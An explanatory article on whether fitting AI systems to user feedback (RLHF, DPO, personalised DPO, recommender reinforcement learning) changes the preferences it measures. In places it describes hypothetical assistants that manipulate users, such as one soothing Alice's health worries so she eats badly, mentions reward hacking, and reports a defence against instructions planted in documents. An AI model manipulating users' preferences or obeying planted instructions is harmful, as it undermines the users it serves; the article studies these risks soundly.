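# Does fitting AI to a person's preferences change those preferences?

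## Learned preferences and what it means to change one

Many AI systems work by learning what people like and giving them more of it. Recommenders, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees on a site or app, learn from clicks, viewing time and ratings. Chatbots built on large language models learn from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Engineers usually treat the preferences behind these signals as already existing, so that the system only has to measure them. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy have begun to ask whether measuring and serving a preference also changes it.

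A YouTube user plays two or three songs by a band on a Friday evening, out of mild curiosity. The recommender logs the plays and offers more songs, then interviews and concert films, and by Sunday night the casual listener is an obsessed fan. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) begins with a similar case, offered as an illustration without data. The case has at least two interpretations: the recommender may have introduced the band to someone who was already inclined to love it, or it may have created that preference.

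Four claims about such a weekend are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence: that the recommender could score better by turning the listener into a fan, that the listener behaved differently, that the listener's preferences changed, and that the change was bad.

A preference is a person's disposition to rank or choose one option over another. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists either infer it from what people choose, which they call revealed preference, or ask people, which they call stated preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may not answer honestly and that the wording of a question can sway them. Choices can also mislead, because people often choose things they would rather not have chosen. Recommenders rely mainly on revealed preference, since past behaviour has predicted behaviour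 better than ratings have. Chatbot training has relied more on stated preference, in the form of comparisons by paid raters.

### From comparisons to a score

To train a chatbot on such comparisons, a developer has to turn them into numbers. Developers usually do this with a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict how highly a person would rate an output. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model by asking people which of two video clips was better. Each clip showed one or two seconds of a simulated robot or an Atari game. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a scoring rule for by hand.

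The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person picks A is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points also predicts the chance of winning.

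Training starts from arbitrary scores and adjusts them to fit the recorded choices. For a prompt $x$, with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is very close to 1. The scores therefore summarize how often people chose one thing over another.

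What a reward model learns depends heavily on whose preferences it is trained on. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Any two of these contractors agreed about 73% of the time. In a separate check, reward models predicted the choices of raters from their own training group with 72% accuracy, and those of raters outside it with 70%. A single reward model thus averages over people who disagree, though a developer can also fit one to a single user.

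Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's scores to train a language model. In the version Ouyang and colleagues used, the developer first trains the language model on example answers written by people, then collects comparisons and fits the reward model. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and KL measures how much the two differ in the answers they give. Without the penalty, training can push the language model towards odd outputs that the reward model overrates. Lambert (2025), in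 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF within what is now a longer sequence of training steps, where it mostly governs style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Developers use a different kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Read backwards, this means that a language model's own probabilities imply a reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, where only differences count,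 and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the model implies a 67% chance that a person prefers the chosen answer. Further training pushes the two probabilities apart until the implied percentages match the choices in the data as closely as possible.

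### The assumption that people stay put

Both methods treat every comparison as a measurement of one fixed quantity. In the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, a single hidden reward function generates the whole dataset. That function doesn't change over time, so the formula can't represent changes in a rater's preferences, let alone changes caused by the answers she reads. Lambert lists this kind of drift, over a long run of labelling, among the influences on real decisions that reward models leave out. A developer can collect new comparisons and train again, as Ouyang and colleagues describe doing in rounds. This gives a more recent measurement but doesn't show whether anyone's preferences changed, or why.

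The omission mattered little for InstructGPT, because most of the raters were not customers. It matters more when applications gather feedback from their own users, through thumbs-up buttons or by showing a user two answers and asking which is better. The people whose judgements train the system are then also exposed to its output.

Critics have attacked the assumption on several grounds. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list it among the faults of treating a person's values as a reward function at all. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a novice who becomes an expert wants different answers. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence from psychology that hunger, age and the wording of a question affect what people choose. They also cite evidence that choosing an option can make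 a person like it more, mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain.

People's stated preferences about AI may stay fairly stable even as they use it more. In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described in November 2023 how they wanted AI models to behave. The share of them using AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When shown their old statements, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences. The question made agreement easy because it showed people their own words, and broad wishes about AI behaviour may be steadier than a taste in music. Still, the result counts against assuming that heavy use must have changed what people say they want.

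### What counts as an induced shift

An induced preference shift is a change in a person's preferences that would not have occurred without the system, or with a different one. The term comes from Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, with a value for every item the recommender could show. They then ask how $u_t$ would change over time under different recommenders. Several things other than an induced preference shift can produce the same log of clicks.

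A person may choose differently simply because she has learned a fact. Suppose the listener had skipped the band's best album because she dislikes live recordings and mistakenly believed it was one. A video corrects the mistake and she plays the album all weekend, but her dislike of live recordings hasn't changed. Kanwal and Tran use separate mathematical symbols for beliefs about the world and preferences, while allowing each to depend on the other. By contrast, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state". This is convenient for studying influence in general, but it doesn't distinguish a listener who has learned a fact from one whose preferences have changed.

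Tiredness can also look like a change in preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which there is a chance, after each item, that the user has had enough for the session and would gain nothing from the next one, even though their taste in content hasn't changed. A break is a rough test of this, because a user whose interest returns the next morning was probably just tired.

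Behaviour can change permanently without any change in preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl may not be helping the guest. Their model splits the user into an impulsive part, which carries on whenever the last item appealed to it, and a deliberate part, which decides whether to stay when it didn't. If a platform shifts towards content that triggers the impulse more often, sessions get longer even though the deliberate part values each item as before.

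That verdict depends on how "preference" is defined. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate part's wishes as the real preferences. Franklin and colleagues also include automatic and unconscious liking, so the pull of the crisps counts as a preference too. If a platform strengthened that pull, it would be changing a preference by their definition, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues would see it as making a preference harder to act on.

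Finally, the system may only have improved its estimate of the person's preferences. In the backflip experiment, the reward model kept changing as comparisons came in, but nothing suggests that the raters had revised their idea of a backflip. Likewise, a recommender that shows a wide mix on Friday and a narrow one on Sunday may have found a taste that was there from the start. Someone reading the log may not be able to tell whether the system got better at estimating a preference or the preference shifted toward what the system offered.

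### Compared with what?

People's tastes change even without a recommender. The listener might have heard the band at a friend's house. To say that the system caused the shift, we need to know what she would have come to want otherwise, which is the baseline. Suppose her liking for the band rose from 2 to 7 on a ten-point scale, and would have reached 5 with a recommender that picked songs at random. Her liking rose by 5 points, but compared with the random recommender, this one caused only 2 of them. Compared with a rival service that would also have brought her to 7, it caused none.

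No single baseline is correct, and a claim about induced shift is incomplete without one. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues considered how preferences would develop in a user who could see and weigh everything on offer. Since no such user exists, they used a random recommender as a stand-in and called the resulting drift "natural". That term is somewhat generous, because random recommendations from a catalogue full of one genre also push people towards that genre. A system can also keep a person's preferences from changing. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues describes a hypothetical user, Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot goes on encouraging those patterns, which he would have come to question if left alone. Comparing Charlie's preferences before and after would show no change, so the effect is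 visible only against a baseline of how they would have developed without the chatbot.

Clicks alone cannot show whether a recommender changed a person's preferences. Each person lives through only one history, so a log made under one recommender doesn't record what the same person would have clicked under another. Clicks also depend on what was on the screen. In the choice model that Carroll and colleagues used in their 2022 simulations, the chance of picking a type of item is proportional to its share of the screen multiplied by $e^{\beta u \cdot x}$, where $u \cdot x$ is the value the user puts on the item and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks what she values. Suppose a band fills a fifth of a listener's screen and she likes it no more than anything else, so it gets 20% of her clicks. Its share of her clicks rises to 60% if the recommender gives it three fifths of the screen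 and her taste stays the same, or if the screen stays the same and her taste strengthens enough to multiply the band's $e^{\beta u \cdot x}$ by six.

A platform knows what it showed, so it can tell those two apart. But it can infer only the product of $\beta$ and $u \cdot x$, so it cannot distinguish a user whose likes and dislikes have all grown stronger from one who has merely begun to choose less haphazardly. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method must assume a rule for how preferences turn into choices, and that even then, different preferences may fit the same clicks. The problem is general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that behaviour alone cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that a person is systematically acting against her own preferences. Choosing between such explanations requires something from outside the log, such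 as random assignment of people to different systems, direct questions, or an assumption that the researcher is prepared to defend.

Even a well-measured shift in preferences leaves open whether anything went wrong. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation, though they do not sharply define the borders. Their discussion suggests that whether a preference changed is a causal question, while permissibility depends partly on what the person wants her preferences to be (her meta-preferences) and partly on how the change came about. They draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers influence manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice, and on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to influences that work only because the person is unaware of them. By these standards, a listener who knows why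 the next song is playing and comes to love the band by listening has changed permissibly. A listener who becomes equally devoted because autoplay kept going through the night, when she was too tired to choose, is closer to a victim of manipulation.

Asking the person afterwards does not always settle whether the change was permissible. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, imagine Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health increases her satisfaction more reliably than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and truly content, which would have horrified her at the start. Her contentment is poor evidence that the change was permissible, because the assistant's influence produced it.

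## How systems are fitted to one person's feedback

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B and pick it with probability 0.9, while the other 40% prefer B just as strongly. If a developer pools their choices, A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts this to a score gap of log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. The true gap is +2.20 for users in the first group and −2.20 for users in the second, so the pooled gap matches neither group. A population of nearly indifferent people who each picked A 58% of the time would produce the same pooled gap.

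Training then amplifies the small gap. If a model begins by giving A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, RLHF multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.32/0.1}$, or about 25, so the model ends up giving A about 96% of the time. The two users in five who would reject A nine times out of ten then get it nearly always. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* uses a similar split, between raters who want direct answers and raters who want caveats, and adds that a person can be in the minority on formality, length and tone at once.

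In this example, a system that always gives A matches 58% of choices, while one that adapts to each user's group could match 90%. Identifying a user's group requires user-level feedback, meaning ratings, choices or reactions linked to the user who gave them.

### Recommenders

Recommenders have long had records of which account clicked on what. A common way to use them is to give every user and every item an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest design, the recommender scores an item for a user by multiplying the matching numbers in their embeddings and adding up the results. A user with the embedding (2, −1) and a video with (1, 0.5) get a score of 1.5, while a video with (−1, 1) gets −3. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for, and training adjusts them all until the videos a user watched score higher than the ones she skipped.

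Large platforms use much more data to describe a user. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose apps have about 400 million daily users. The recommender combines the user's identity, age and gender with her 20 most recent videos, up to 256 videos that she engaged with strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. For each video, it also uses how long she watched and whether she liked it, shared it, commented on it or pressed "dislike".

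From this description, a recommender predicts what the user will do with each candidate video. A traditional system estimates separate probabilities for a click, a long view, a like and so on, and adds them up with weights:

$$s(u,i) = \sum_k w_k\, \hat p_k(u,i).$$

Suppose a long view has a weight of 1 and a like has a weight of 5. A video with a 50% chance of a long view and a 2% chance of a like scores 0.6, so it ranks below one with chances of 40% and 6%, which scores 0.7. If likes also had a weight of 1, the first video would rank higher. The ranking therefore depends on both the user's predicted behaviour and the weights engineers choose. Engineers at Kuaishou have to balance hundreds of goals, some of which serve creators or the company.

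Newer recommenders use a reward model, as chatbot training does. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented an early version of the Kuaishou system, which generates a list of videos much as a language model generates a sentence. They wanted to use DPO, which needs a chosen and a rejected option for the same request. But a recommender usually shows a user only one list per request, so the user has no second list to compare it with.

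Their solution was to compare lists using a reward model, which they trained on logs to predict outcomes such as watch time, follows and likes for a given user and list. For a 1% sample of the training data, the recommender generated 128 candidate lists and the reward model scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring lists became the chosen and rejected options for DPO. After each round of DPO, the improved recommender generated new lists and the process repeated.

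These "preference pairs" are forecasts of engagement arranged in the format that DPO expects, with no human comparison involved. Deng and colleagues also used the reward model to grade the results offline, which gives an advantage to a recommender trained to score well on that same model. Their live test is better evidence. On 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic, total watch time rose by 1.68% compared with the existing system, against 1.21% for a version without the preference step. They acknowledge that the model was weaker on likes and other interactions.

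By June 2025 the team had replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, and the hand-tuned weights with a learned "preference score". The network that produces the score takes both the user and the video as input, so in effect it can weigh a like differently for different people. Its training labels are still views, likes and similar actions. The recommender generates 512 candidates for each sampled user and learns to favour those that score above the batch average.

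*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that is rewarded directly for users' real behaviour. This is an attempt to avoid reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its reward model. Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If she watched a clip for at least as long as 36 of 40 comparable ones, it scores 0.9. Viewings that score in the top quarter of a training batch count as +1, an explicit "dislike" counts as −1, and everything else counts as 0.

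This removes the reward model's errors, but watching is still only a proxy for wanting to watch. Something a person keeps watching without wanting to can still score very well. The score is also relative to the user's own history, so if she gradually comes to watch everything for longer, reaching the same percentile takes a longer viewing, and the reward doesn't reflect the overall rise.

What a platform counts as reward affects how its users behave. On Kuaishou's main app, the reward model raised comments by 15.5% over the previous system, whereas the reward based on watching raised them by only 0.9% but did slightly better on time spent in the app. The team also compared training only on reactions to the older system's suggestions with training that included reactions to the new recommender's own, which by then made up a quarter of traffic. Comments fell by 5.0% with the first method and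 rose by 6.4% with the second. Including the new recommender's suggestions makes engineering sense, since a system learns most from feedback on its own output. But it also means that the recommender's earlier suggestions helped produce the behaviour it is now trained on as evidence of preference.

A further test sent all of a small group's requests to the new system. Likes on the main app rose by 15%, but views of newly uploaded videos with little viewing history fell by 45%, a trend the team called concerning. The fall in views reflects a change in what people were shown, which by itself is weak evidence about what they wanted.

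Other companies use similar methods. *GenRec* (2026) reports that a recommender trained with reinforcement learning raised clicks by 9.5% and transactions by 8.7% in a month-long test on the homepage of JD, a Chinese online retailer. JD then deployed it fully. *ReAlign* (2026) lists other versions in shopping search and advertising.

Surveys are the main exception to this reliance on passive signals. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to questions that appear in the video feed. Users give each video they are asked about a score from one to five for how closely it fits their interests, as PPC Land reports in *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta presents these stated preferences as a correction to likes and watch time. Few users answer such questions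 often, however, so the system must predict most people's answers from other data. Meta also judges the result partly by engagement and retention, so the survey only supplements behavioural signals.

### Profiles and memory in the prompt

The simplest way to personalise a chatbot is to give the language model information about the user without changing the model. The system inserts a description of the user or a list of remembered facts before her question. According to *PRISM-X*, most deployed chatbots that personalise use this method. The paper tested two forms of it. One gave the model the user's demographic details, such as age, gender and employment. The other added a short profile written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from her description of what she wanted, her past conversations and her ratings of the answers.

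A written profile has the advantage that a person can read and correct it. But it can leave out whatever the user never put into words, and demographic details can lead the model to guess from stereotypes. Every answer also takes more computation, because the model has to process the profile each time.

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) fills in the profile from comparisons. It starts with a fixed list of labels such as "concise", "empathetic" and "analytic". For each pair of answers a user has judged, a search adds labels to the prompt one at a time, keeping those that most increase the model's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For a new question, the system finds the most similar old question and reuses its labels.

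Systems look up similar questions because one person's tastes vary by situation. In one dataset that Yu and colleagues examined, the same user preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne and flowing prose for advice on last-minute cramming. They call this a "contextual preference shift", but the user may have had both preferences all along.

Chatbots with memory often apply a user's preference in situations that don't call for it. *PairPref* (2026) gave eight models pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request were the same, but only one situation called for applying the preference. The models tended to apply it in both. A chatbot that does this can make a narrow preference look like a general one, and the user will then see answers that fit the preference more often than she would have asked for.

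### Personalised direct preference optimisation

A second family of methods changes the model's numbers. Training a whole model for each user would be expensive, and few users give enough feedback for it, so these methods share most of what they learn. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few base rewards common to everyone:

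$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k \lambda_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y).$$

In the opening example, a single base reward with a gap of 2.20 between A and B would be enough. Users in the first group would have a weight of +1 and users in the second a weight of −1. Once the base rewards are in place, the system only has to estimate a few weights for a new user, which Shenfeld and colleagues did from ten responses. Using so few weights depends on the assumption that people differ in only a few ways. The method cannot capture a taste that no combination of base rewards can express.

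Personalised direct preference optimisation, or P-DPO, applies the same idea without a separate reward model. The method comes from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). It gives each user $u$ an embedding $e_u$, built as a weighted mix of $K$ shared vectors:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} V_k.$$

All users share the same vectors $V_k$, and only the weights $w_{u,k}$ differ between users. If one vector encouraged brevity and another caution, a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would get mostly brief answers, though in practice the vectors have no such labels. The system places the embedding before the user's question as if it were a short piece of text. In the version *PRISM-X* used, the embedding is ten tokens long. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but these ten don't correspond to actual words.

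Training adjusts the language model, the shared vectors and the personal weights together. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, define the implied score gap for user $u$ as

$$\Delta(u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}.$$

This is the quantity inside ordinary DPO, except that the model $\pi$ now also sees who is asking. The loss is

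$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{P\text{-}DPO}} = -\alpha \log \sigma\big(\Delta(u)\big) - (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\big(\Delta(u_0)\big),$$

where $u_0$ is a generic user and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Every comparison therefore teaches the model twice. The first term fits the person who made the choice, and the second fits the generic user, whose embedding learns from everyone. When a stranger arrives, the system uses the generic embedding.

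With enough data and a flexible enough model, P-DPO would recover all the numbers in the opening example, learning a gap of +2.20 for the first group, −2.20 for the second and +0.32 for a new user. At $\alpha = 0$ it trains only the generic embedding, which amounts to ordinary DPO on pooled data. At $\alpha = 1$ it never trains the generic embedding, so it can't make sensible predictions for a new user.

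Ordinary DPO on pooled data can also personalise answers a little, though it isn't designed to. People who want different things often ask different questions, so a model can learn which style of answer usually suits each kind of question. This may partly explain why the real people in *PRISM-X* liked the personalised version only slightly more than the pooled one.

A P-DPO embedding reflects only the ratings it was trained on. In *PRISM-X*, the personalised model still answered returning participants according to ratings they had given two years earlier. Updating the embedding would require new ratings and more training.

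### Learning from replies and steering a frozen model

Most users rarely rate anything, but they do reply, for example to say that the code crashed or to ask for something shorter. These replies are harder to use than ratings, or than the heart reactions Meta has used to train a model, because they don't come with a score.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to turn replies into a training signal without asking anyone to label them. Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from another version of its own behaviour. After the model has answered and the user has replied, the system shows the same model the original question again, this time with the user's reply attached as a hint about what is coming. It then calculates how likely each token of the original answer would have been with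 that hint. The signal for token $y_i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's reply and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model says yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains that she wanted only one word. When the model's answer is rescored with the complaint included, the extra words get a lower probability. If the probability of one of them fell from 0.5 to 0.05, its signal would be log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. The probability of the opening "yes" would fall little or not at all, so the correction would apply mainly to the explanation.

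Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on about 14,000 real conversations with older chatbots. Most scores on tests of instruction-following and general helpfulness rose modestly. That experiment pooled everyone's replies. They tested personalisation on simulated users, programs that stand in for people, so it is less clear how well the method follows a real person over time. They also prove that the signal tracks the user's hidden reward, but only under idealised assumptions about how people reply and how the model interprets those replies. A real reply can just as easily reflect a new task or a passing mood.

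It is also possible to personalise a model without any training. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, use activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it is writing. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. For each past session $s$, UPSHIFT records the hidden state for the first answer, $h_{s,0}$, and for an answer after the user has asked for changes, $h_{s,1}$. It averages the differences over the user's $S$ sessions:

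$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (h_{s,1} - h_{s,0}).$$

When the user asks something new, the system adds $\alpha v_u$ to the hidden state at one layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ideally, details specific to each session cancel out and leave a direction such as "shorter" or "show the derivation". The model's weights stay frozen, and the system needs neither a written profile nor the old conversations to answer.

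The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users. For the smaller of two models, the best version of the method raised the Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, enough to win about 80% of head-to-head comparisons. Steering with another user's vector, or in the opposite direction, did not produce the same benefit, so the vectors carried something specific to each user. But the simulated users were LinkedIn profiles with no stated preferences about how a chatbot should answer, and a language model judged which answer each profile's owner would like. The experiment may mostly show that UPSHIFT can recover a language model's guesses about what an accountant or a nurse would want.

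UPSHIFT gives every session equal weight, which makes sense if the preference is stable. But if a user asked for shorter answers in ten sessions and then, as she learned the subject, for longer ones in the next ten, her vector could end up close to zero. To track her current preference, the method would need to discount old sessions or detect the change.

### Tracking change without asking what caused it

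Several recent systems try to follow changes in a user's preferences, which engineers call preference drift. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes one called PAHF, built for AI agents that shop online or control robots. The agent keeps a written memory for each user. If an instruction is ambiguous and the memory doesn't help, the agent asks the user before acting. When the user corrects a mistake, the agent updates the memory.

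Their running example is a user called Kate. On the first day, the agent asks what she likes to drink, and she says Coke. On the second day, it brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea when she feels that way. On the third day, it brings her tea, but she now wants coffee. The agent didn't avoid the mistake on the third day by asking first because it was confident and had no reason to ask.

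Updating after corrections also reduces errors in the mathematical analysis. At each round $t$ the user has a hidden preference state $M^*_t$, and the agent makes an error whenever its action differs from the best one under that state. Suppose the state switches at most $K$ times in $T$ rounds and the agent never faces an ambiguous request. If the agent ignores corrections, its errors grow in proportion to $T$. If it updates after its first error, it makes at most about one error per switch, or about five errors for five switches in a thousand rounds. Ambiguous requests add errors, which the agent can reduce by asking questions in advance.

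The proof does not depend on why the switches happen. In the experiments, the researchers cause them by changing the user's persona partway through, and the agent has to adapt.

Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, model a more gradual kind of drift. Their system summarises product reviews and tries to emphasise what each reader cares about. It represents her interests as a list of weights $w_t$ over aspects such as durability and price, which add up to 1, and measures drift by adding up all the changes:

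$$V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_1.$$

If a reader's weights move from 60% on durability and 40% on price to 50% on each, $V$ rises by 0.2. The system has no direct access to these weights, so it keeps an estimate of them. It raises the estimated weights on the aspects a summary emphasised when she rates that summary above her usual level, and lowers them when she rates it below.

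Roy and colleagues write that preferences "may evolve with interactions", which comes close to saying that the summaries themselves could change them. But $V$ is the same whether a reader began to care about durability because her last kettle broke or because the system kept showing her reviews about broken kettles. A version of the system that picks reviews partly at random does so less as it learns, so she would gradually see more of what it had already estimated she cared about. If she then rated those summaries highly, the system would treat this as evidence that its estimate of her preferences was correct.

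Recommenders take much the same approach. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes a stage of continuous training whose main purpose is to capture users' "real-time interest changes." This stage adapts to whatever users do next, including what they do in response to the recommender.

Some tests of personalisation are designed so that nothing the assistant says can cause or prevent a change in the simulated user's preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) ties every change to a recorded life event. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets each change before the conversation starts, including the old value, the new value and the session after which it takes effect. About a tenth of its simulated users never change. These designs give the researchers a correct answer to grade the assistant against, but an assistant that would shift a real person's tastes would get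 the same score as one that wouldn't.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, do examine where an apparent change in preference came from. In their example, an assistant has stored that a user likes detailed explanations, then reads that she now wants short summaries. She may have changed her mind, want brevity only in meetings, or be joking. An attacker could also have hidden the sentence in a document as an instruction. Their system can accept the change, limit it to one context, hold it until more evidence arrives or ask the user. In tests it accepted 83.5% of genuine changes and 11.5% of planted ones, though an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded about twice as often.

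CAPTURE distinguishes the user from outsiders, but it has no category for the assistant's own influence. If months of terse answers had led the user to prefer them, and she stated that preference herself, the system would probably classify this as a genuine change. Its one causal test removes a remembered preference and checks whether the assistant's answer would have been different. The test does not measure how the assistant's answers affect the user.

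None of these methods asks whether the system caused the drift. The omission is easy to see if one writes down how a user's preferences $u_t$ might develop:

$$u_{t+1} = f(u_t, a_t, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is what the system did and $\varepsilon_t$ covers everything else in the person's life. The scripted tests leave out $a_t$. PAHF and PREFER allow $u_t$ to change but don't estimate how much of the change depends on $a_t$. Carroll and colleagues did try to estimate this in their 2022 work on recommenders.

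An engineer can defend the omission for many purposes. If Kate wants coffee this morning, the agent should bring it, whatever made her want it. But PAHF measures success by comparing each action with what the user wants at that moment. An agent that kept bringing Kate Coke until she came to prefer it would, from then on, make as few errors as one that had learned to bring her coffee.

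## Formal arguments that an optimiser can gain by changing preferences

An agent that kept bringing Coke to Kate might change her preferences without gaining anything from the change. Or it might score better once her preferences had changed, in which case training could favour whatever behaviour changes them. Theorists have modelled both cases. Their models show what would follow if people changed in a certain way, but not that people actually change that way.

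### Drift that earns the system nothing

Suppose a recommender always shows a user her favourite kind of video and gets one point each time it picks the right kind. Her taste for it starts at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each showing closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + 0.1\,(1-u_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad u_t = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.9^{t}.$$

Her taste rises from 0.64 after one showing to about 0.86 after ten. The recommender earns one point for every showing, so it gains nothing from the change. It would have chosen the same videos for a user whose taste never changed.

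*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses loops of this kind. In its simplest model, a user's interest in an item follows $u_{t+1} = (1+k)u_t + b$ each time the recommender shows it. In the example above, $k=-0.1$ and $b=0.1$, so interest settles at $-b/k = 1$. If $k$ is positive, interest almost always moves exponentially towards one extreme or the other.

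Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests "degenerate" if their distance from the starting point grows without limit. A taste that can never pass 1 doesn't meet that definition, but they allow a bounded scale to be converted to an unbounded one. On the scale $\log(u/(1-u))$, the taste in the example rises from 0.41 to 1.82 in ten steps and would keep rising forever.

Their theorems also cover less predictable users. Suppose a user's interest in an item always has some chance of rising when it is above a threshold, and some chance of falling when it is below. If the recommender keeps showing the item forever, interest is certain to move arbitrarily far from its starting point, though it might come back. It stays away for good if each change is limited in size and, far from the threshold, the average change away from it stays above some fixed positive amount. *Existence conditions for hidden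 feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) extends this work to users whose interests also shift at random.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated five recommenders that each chose 5 items out of 100 at every step, with each click or missed click slightly shifting the user's interest. All five drove interests towards extremes, though the one that chose at random did so most slowly. Only the extra drift under the other four would count as an induced preference shift if measured against the random baseline that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022.

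More accurate recommenders generally caused faster drift, but adding a little randomness to a perfectly accurate one sped up the drift further. The random choices sometimes turned up items for which the user's interest grew especially fast. The best remedies in the simulations were continual random exploration and a catalogue that kept growing, so that no item had to be recommended repeatedly.

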